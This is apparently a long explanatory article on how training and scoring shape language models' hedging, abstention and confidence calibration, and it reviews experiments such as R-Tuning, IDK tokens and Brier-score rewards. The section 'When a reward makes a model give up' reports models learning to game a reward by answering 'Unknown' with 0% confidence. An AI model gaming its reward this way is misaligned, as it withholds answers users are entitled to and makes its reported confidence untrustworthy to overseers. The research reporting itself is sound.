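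In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple method that reduces errors. The method has a model answer a question twice and reply "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. Without a stated scoring rule, it gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Score without it, 1-point penalty | Score with it, 1-point penalty |
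|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the method based on accuracy alone but adopt it after counting errors. When the questions included the scoring rule, the method helped all four models at every penalty. When there was no penalty for errors, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

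The same experiment suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. The models generally abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, so they could adjust to the rule. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method, which is worse than abstaining on every question. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right, and guessed only when guessing raised its expected score, would not have lost points overall, so these models guessed partly because they overestimated their chances.

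The experiment also doesn't show that benchmark scores made the models guess in the first place. To test that, a developer would have to train similar models toward different scoring rules and compare them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose training data and methods. That is plausible, but the pressure to score well still leaves developers a lot of freedom. In the SimpleQA results from 2024, Anthropic's models abstained far more often than most of OpenAI's, although both companies were competing on largely the same benchmarks.

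Accuracy scoring also gives a model no reason to avoid hedges. "I think it's Nouakchott" normally earns the same point as "It's Nouakchott". Assistants used to overuse the opener "Certainly", and Kalai and colleagues argue that a single special test could correct this habit because dropping the word hardly affects scores on other tests. Adding "I think" to doubtful answers should affect scores just as little. The scoring argument can therefore explain why a model guesses a mayor's name, but not why it states the guess without a hedge.

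Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised further objections while discussing a similar exam analogy. One pointed out that pretraining scores a model's probabilities rather than single guesses, so it is unclear what punishing guesses would mean at that stage. The reader thought penalties made more sense in post-training and suspected that the large companies already used them. This objection doesn't affect Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks, which concerns what happens after pretraining. Another reader commented that an AI that told everyone "IDK, man" would not be worth its electricity. If customers also prefer models that answer, reforming the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

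### Abstention at each stage of training

If scoring or human preference makes models express less doubt, abstention should fall during post-training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention with others that have a normal answer. The questions that call for abstention might lack a known answer, rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion or recent events, or leave out something essential. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

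The benchmark defines abstention much more broadly than saying "I don't know". It counts any reply that avoids a definite answer, including one that adds a caveat, asks for missing details or corrects the user's false assumption. A language model labeled the replies, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of a test sample. The benchmark also deals mainly with questions that nobody could answer as asked, whereas the mayor's name is a fact that the model happens to lack.

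To separate the stages of post-training, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The institute has published a copy of the model after each stage:

| Stage | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After example answers | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
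| After human preferences | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After automatically checked rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

(Abstention is the share of questions calling for it on which the model abstained, and accuracy covers questions with a normal answer. Both are averages over the datasets. 8B and 70B stand for 8 and 70 billion parameters.)

Preference training raised abstention by about 10 percentage points at both sizes. This rules out the simplest preference explanation, that raters dislike every sign of doubt. A rater may well like a reply that asks for the dog's weight and still prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I think it's Nouakchott". Preference training could then increase useful abstentions while reducing hedges.

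The last stage rewarded the model for correct mathematics and for following instructions that a program could check. Abstention fell by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. These decreases are consistent with the scoring explanation, since such rewards give credit only for correct results. But they are very small and, with one training run at each size, could be due to chance.

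Example answers had a larger effect on questions where the supplied text lacked a necessary detail. The smaller model abstained on these much less often after this stage than before it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few such questions. If that is right, the model learned the habit of answering from examples in which an answer was almost always available, much as a base model learns it from forum posts.

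The base models had abstention rates of 44% and 49%, although people rarely write "I don't know". This may be partly because people often correct a question's false assumption or give several views on a question of opinion, and both count as abstention here. The labeling model may also have misclassified some of the base models' less orderly replies.

The largest losses came from training models to reason before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were made from:

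| Original model | Reasoning model | Abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

Abstention fell by an average of 24 points, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models do best. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem. They expressed doubt in their reasoning but often left it out of the final answer. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

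Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers have biased such models toward definite replies. But both of these models learned to reason mainly by imitating other models' worked solutions, not directly from such rewards. Rewards may have biased the models that wrote the solutions, and these two may then have learned the habit by imitation. Worked solutions also nearly always end in an answer, whether a person or a program wrote them.

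Reasoning models don't always abstain less than ordinary models. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of the questions that called for it, as often as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's newer models also differed widely in the Arctic science test. The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues measured therefore probably reflects how developers trained two particular models, both now old.

Size made little difference among Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistants. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the questions that called for it. But in the Tülu series, the larger model ended up 15 points ahead of the smaller one. Meta's 8-billion-parameter assistant abstained as often as the final Tülu model with 70 billion, so for this kind of abstention, the choice of post-training can matter as much as a ninefold difference in size.

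### What imitation still explains

None of these later influences has to create the plain style from nothing, because most forum answers are already plain, and so were GPT-2's. Preference training starts from these habits. In the formula for its best possible result, the probability of an answer after training is its earlier probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the score. The effects of human text and human preference therefore combine:

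| Share of answers hedged in the pretraining text | Hedged after pretraining | Hedged after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 23% |

(This assumes, as before, that people choose the plain version 53% of the time and that β is 0.1. It also assumes that the base model copies the rate in its text exactly.)

In this example, preference training reduces hedging in both models, but the model that learned from more hedged text still hedges seven times as often as the other. A low rate of hedging in an assistant could therefore come from either pretraining text or later training, and looking only at finished assistants can't show how much each contributes.

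Post-training can involve imitation as well as reward. A model trained on example answers learns to imitate them, so the argument about the town's mayor applies again if the people or models that wrote those examples knew the answers. Evidence that a model became more confident during post-training is therefore not enough to show that preferences or scores caused the change.

An experiment that varied both the pretraining text and the preference training could separate their effects. Researchers would train two base models on the same text, except that they would add hedges to a large share of the answers in one version. They would then train one copy of each model on ordinary human choices and another on choices with any preference for or against hedging removed, for instance by comparing only answers that hedge to the same degree. All four models would answer the same questions, with no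 mention of confidence in the prompt.

If the model with more hedges in its pretraining text still hedged more than the other after ordinary preference training, the influence of that text would have survived, whereas equal hedging would mean that later training had erased it. The two models trained on balanced choices would show how much of the plain style remains when preference training doesn't favor it. To test the scoring explanation, researchers could add a final stage that rewards correct answers in all the models and penalizes errors in half of them, and count abstentions separately from hedges. Pretraining is expensive, so they would probably have to start with small models, whose habits may differ from those of the largest ones.

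## Does changing the training answers change how a model expresses doubt?

Changing the training answers changes how often a model expresses doubt, sometimes by a large amount. Getting the model to express doubt on the right questions is harder. Answers copied from people reflect gaps in those people's knowledge rather than the model's, so the more successful methods use the model's own mistakes. All the experiments described here start from an existing model, since training a competitive one from scratch would cost far more.

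### Inviting doubt in the prompt

The easiest change is to the prompt. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked three base models questions that have no right answer because they contradict common sense or involve invented concepts. Although the prompt explicitly allowed the models to refuse, they refused only 2% to 28% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

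Telling a model that it may refuse is a weaker hint than showing it example answers that refuse. Zhou and colleagues put solved examples into GPT-3's prompt, but these contained strengtheners or hedges rather than abstentions. Neither experiment shows whether a base model would abstain on the right questions after seeing example answers that abstain.

### Why copying "I don't know" isn't enough

Whoever writes example answers for training can't see what the model knows. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, discussed this problem in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, covered in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, one of his examples was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to give answers it knows if it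 already knew the title, but to make something up if it didn't.

Example answers can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spells out Schulman's argument and applies it to open models that learn by copying ChatGPT's answers. An open model learns to withhold knowledge when ChatGPT abstains on a question that the open model could answer, and an "I don't know" from a human writer would have the same effect. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes the same problem of hidden knowledge as a result of training on pretraining text.

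Schulman concluded that a model can learn how to express doubt from examples, but needs rewards to learn when to express it. In reward training, the model writes its own answers and gets a score for each. Invented answers are usually wrong, so they score badly in the long run. Goldberg points out that rewards can fail too, because a model that never writes "I don't know" is never rewarded for it. He suggests starting with some examples, then giving right answers a very high score, abstentions a fairly low one and wrong answers a strongly negative one. He warns that these scores are hard to set, and that the model may learn to abstain too often.

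Goldberg also argues that truthful answers require reward training, because nobody knows what the model knows. But trainers can find out, at least roughly, by asking the model questions before they write the examples.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues' method, R-Tuning, does this in four steps:

1. The base model answers every question in a training set once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the right ones.
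3. They write a training example for each question, consisting of the right answer followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong.
4. They train the model on these examples in the usual way.

The same question can therefore get different labels for different models. Zhang and colleagues count "I am unsure" as a refusal, although it is strictly a hedge because it follows an answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes another version, in which "I don't know" replaces the answer.

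The effect on questions without a right answer was very large. These are the refusal rates for LLaMA-13B, the largest of the three models:

| Question set | Base model, allowed to refuse | Trained on right answers only | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 24% | 6% | 96% |
| NEC | 5% | 2% | 98% |
| SelfAware | 28% | 12% | 97% |

Training on right answers alone made this model and the smallest one refuse less often, as Schulman's argument predicts, but it made the middle-sized one refuse more often. R-Tuning raised the refusal rate to at least 87% for every model and question set. However, a model that was unsure about everything would score 100% on this test, so the test doesn't show whether the models express doubt on the right questions.

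Better evidence comes from questions that do have answers. Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is 100 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary training in 10 of 12 comparisons. With LLaMA-13B, it raised the score on MLU from 52 to 69 for subjects in the training set and from 67 to 77 for subjects outside it. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the gain was less than half a point for subjects in the training set but 13 points for new ones. The middle-sized model did slightly worse with R-Tuning on the new ParaRel subjects. Average precision also rises when a model gets more questions right, so part of these gains may not come from better expressed doubt.

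One answer per question is a crude test of knowledge. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning then trains it to say "I am sure" about those guesses. This may explain why the smallest model scored about 25 on MMLU with either kind of training.

A variant of the method replaces this test with ten answers to each question and measures how much they differ:

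$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

$p_j$ is the share of the ten answers that give answer $j$. The value of $u$ is 0 if all ten agree, 0.61 if seven give one answer and three give another, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The half of the questions with the highest $u$ get the label "I am unsure". This variant scored higher than the original in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU.

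The variant also did better in all 12 comparisons than a model with ordinary training that answered each test question ten times and used the share of its most common answer as its confidence. This surprised the researchers, because the ten-answer method measures doubt directly on the test questions. They suggest that learning to predict doubt also changes how the model processes easier questions, and they found that it answered more questions correctly.

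The choice of which questions to answer with "I don't know" in training seems essential, since using that answer for randomly chosen questions didn't teach the Llama 2 model described earlier when to abstain.

### A special token for not knowing

R-Tuning requires a collection of questions, but ordinary text can also reveal what a model doesn't know. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token called IDK to the vocabulary of existing models and continued their pretraining. When a model's most probable next token is wrong, their method moves part of the training target from the actual next token to IDK. The share it moves is

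$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{actual}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{actual}}$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token, $p_{\text{max}}$ is the highest probability it gave to any token, and $\Pi$ is a cap, which the researchers set at 1/2.

Suppose the text reads "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott", but the model gives "Nouadhibou" a probability of 0.5 and "Nouakchott" only 0.2. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3. Ordinary training would push the model toward a probability of 1 for "Nouakchott". With the new target, the penalty is

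$$-0.7 \ln p(\text{Nouakchott}) - 0.3 \ln p(\text{IDK})$$

which is lowest when the model gives 0.7 to "Nouakchott" and 0.3 to IDK. If "Nouakchott" had already been the model's favorite, the target would stay the same, and an extra penalty would discourage any probability on IDK. The cap ensures that IDK never becomes a better prediction than the actual token.

Cohen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B this way on a billion tokens from the Pile, then had it complete factual sentences:

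| Test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | IDK, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% → 40.6% | 51.9% → 16.5% | 42.9% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% → 65.5% | 28.8% → 8.5% | 26.0% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% → 44.3% | 54.2% → 17.2% | 38.5% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% → 52.0% | 48.0% → 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA | 35.5% → 20.5% | 64.5% → 5.7% | 73.8% |

(The shares of wrong answers and of IDK follow from the published precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly.)

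On TriviaQA, errors fell by more than half with no loss of right answers. On PopQA, errors fell by more than 90%, but the model also lost about 40% of its right answers.

To check whether the extra text had caused the change, the researchers trained another copy of Mistral on the same text with the ordinary penalty. Its scores hardly differed from the original model's. The training text for both copies contained equally few admissions of ignorance, so a model can learn to abstain without examples of people doing it, provided that training responds to its mistakes.

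Much of the improvement was also available without training. On PopQA, 78% of the trained model's attempted answers were right. When the researchers instead discarded the original model's answers whose first token had a probability below a tuned limit, 65% of the remaining answers were right. Drawing several answers and accepting one only if most agreed in meaning raised this to 69%. All three methods kept nearly the same number of right answers. The original model's probabilities already contained much of the information needed to decide when to abstain, and training helped the model use it.

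Without the cap and the extra penalty, the models learned to predict IDK almost all the time. Even with both, training failed for the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. They gave the new token such a low initial probability that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the penalty enormous. At the worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got none of its predictions right.

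The IDK token is also hard to use in longer texts, where it is likely to appear somewhere. When the researchers tested Mistral's summaries, they ignored the token, and the summaries were only slightly worse than before. The trained model sometimes expressed doubt in ordinary words too. In a sample of 200 answers that didn't contain the correct one, 16% were abstentions such as "unknown" or "mystery". That count covers only the trained model, so it doesn't show whether the training made such words more common.

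Cohen and colleagues suggest using their method from the start of pretraining, but they considered this too expensive to test. None of the experiments described here varied how often the pretraining text hedges. They show that later training can override the unhedged style, but not how much of that style came from the pretraining text.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A percentage can show how strong a model's doubt is, which "I am unsure" can't. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, with its measured accuracy as the target. *ConfTuner* (2025) instead uses the Brier score as a training penalty, which is lowest on average when the model chooses the available confidence value closest to its real chance of being right.

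Damani and colleagues use the Brier score in a reward. Their model reasons about a question, answers it, reviews how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

An answer with 60% confidence has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it is right and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it is wrong. The reward is therefore 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 if it is right and 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 if it is wrong.

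| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward, 60% chance of being right | Average reward, 10% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $2pq - q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were for correctness alone, a mayor's name with a 10% chance of being right would earn 0.1 on average whatever confidence the model stated.

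*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same formula by starting from benchmarks that penalize wrong answers. Suppose a test sets a confidence threshold $t$ and gives $1-t$ points for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. A model with confidence $q$ should answer only if $t$ is below $q$. If it follows this rule, its average score over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 is $q - q^2/2$ when its answer is right and $-q^2/2$ when it is wrong, exactly half the reward in Damani and colleagues' formula. The model can therefore state a single percentage instead of deciding separately at every threshold whether to answer.

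Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text, from which they had often removed one or both of the relevant ones. They also trained a copy with a reward for correctness alone and tested both on similar questions and on six other question sets:

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
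|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. On the other sets, the error was about half as large as with the correctness reward, but still substantial. The trained model sometimes stated high confidence, for the same question, in several answers that couldn't all be right.

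Instructing a model to examine its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than training with the Brier score did. For the model trained only for correctness, adding this instruction to the prompt lowered the error on similar questions from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 without the instruction.

For mathematics, the researchers also tried preparing the model with 500 examples in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, analyzed the uncertainty of solutions. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 51% to 44%. They suspect the examples made the model forget some of what it had learned. The method in *RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the combined reward but also draws on the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

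### When a reward makes a model give up

The Brier score needs the reward for correctness beside it. On its own, it encourages a model to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models do learn this. They trained the small model Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on questions like those in Damani and colleagues' experiment:

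| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the reward subtracts twice the Brier score, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p^2 - p$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence counts as wrong but earns zero, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on any question it is more likely to get wrong than right. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, and the trained model did sometimes reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

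Some users might want that, since they may prefer no answer to one that is probably wrong. But the same reward had very different effects elsewhere. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but dropped to almost zero on another, even on easy problems that the model trained only for correctness solved 53% of the time.

Both studies also test whether scoring rules make models overconfident, because they compare rewards on the same starting model. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards that don't encourage giving up, and the one for correctness alone generally led to the most overconfidence. But Damani and colleagues' base model was badly overconfident in its stated percentages before any reward training, so rewarding correct answers can't be the only cause. Both studies used small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

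### Choosing "Unknown" because it is there

A model can abstain more often without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems whose answers were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding the option to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

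The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option from the problems on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% of these problems right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they could have answered some of them. But a model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would get about 67%, so "Unknown" may have been a reasonable reply to many of them. Yet when the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, the models' replies described the problem as unanswerable, rather than too hard for the model, at least 94.6% of the time.

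Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate at which models chose the third option by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But the models' choices also depended on the problem. They chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the right answer than when the answer was true or false, and more often on problems that required more steps.

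Post-training seems to contribute to the habit of answering "Unknown". Ling and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 4. In the small models, the post-trained versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, while in the larger ones the difference mostly disappeared. The researchers suggest that models learn to respond the same way to questions that have no answer and questions that are merely too difficult, because the example answer in both cases is an abstention that doesn't indicate the reason.
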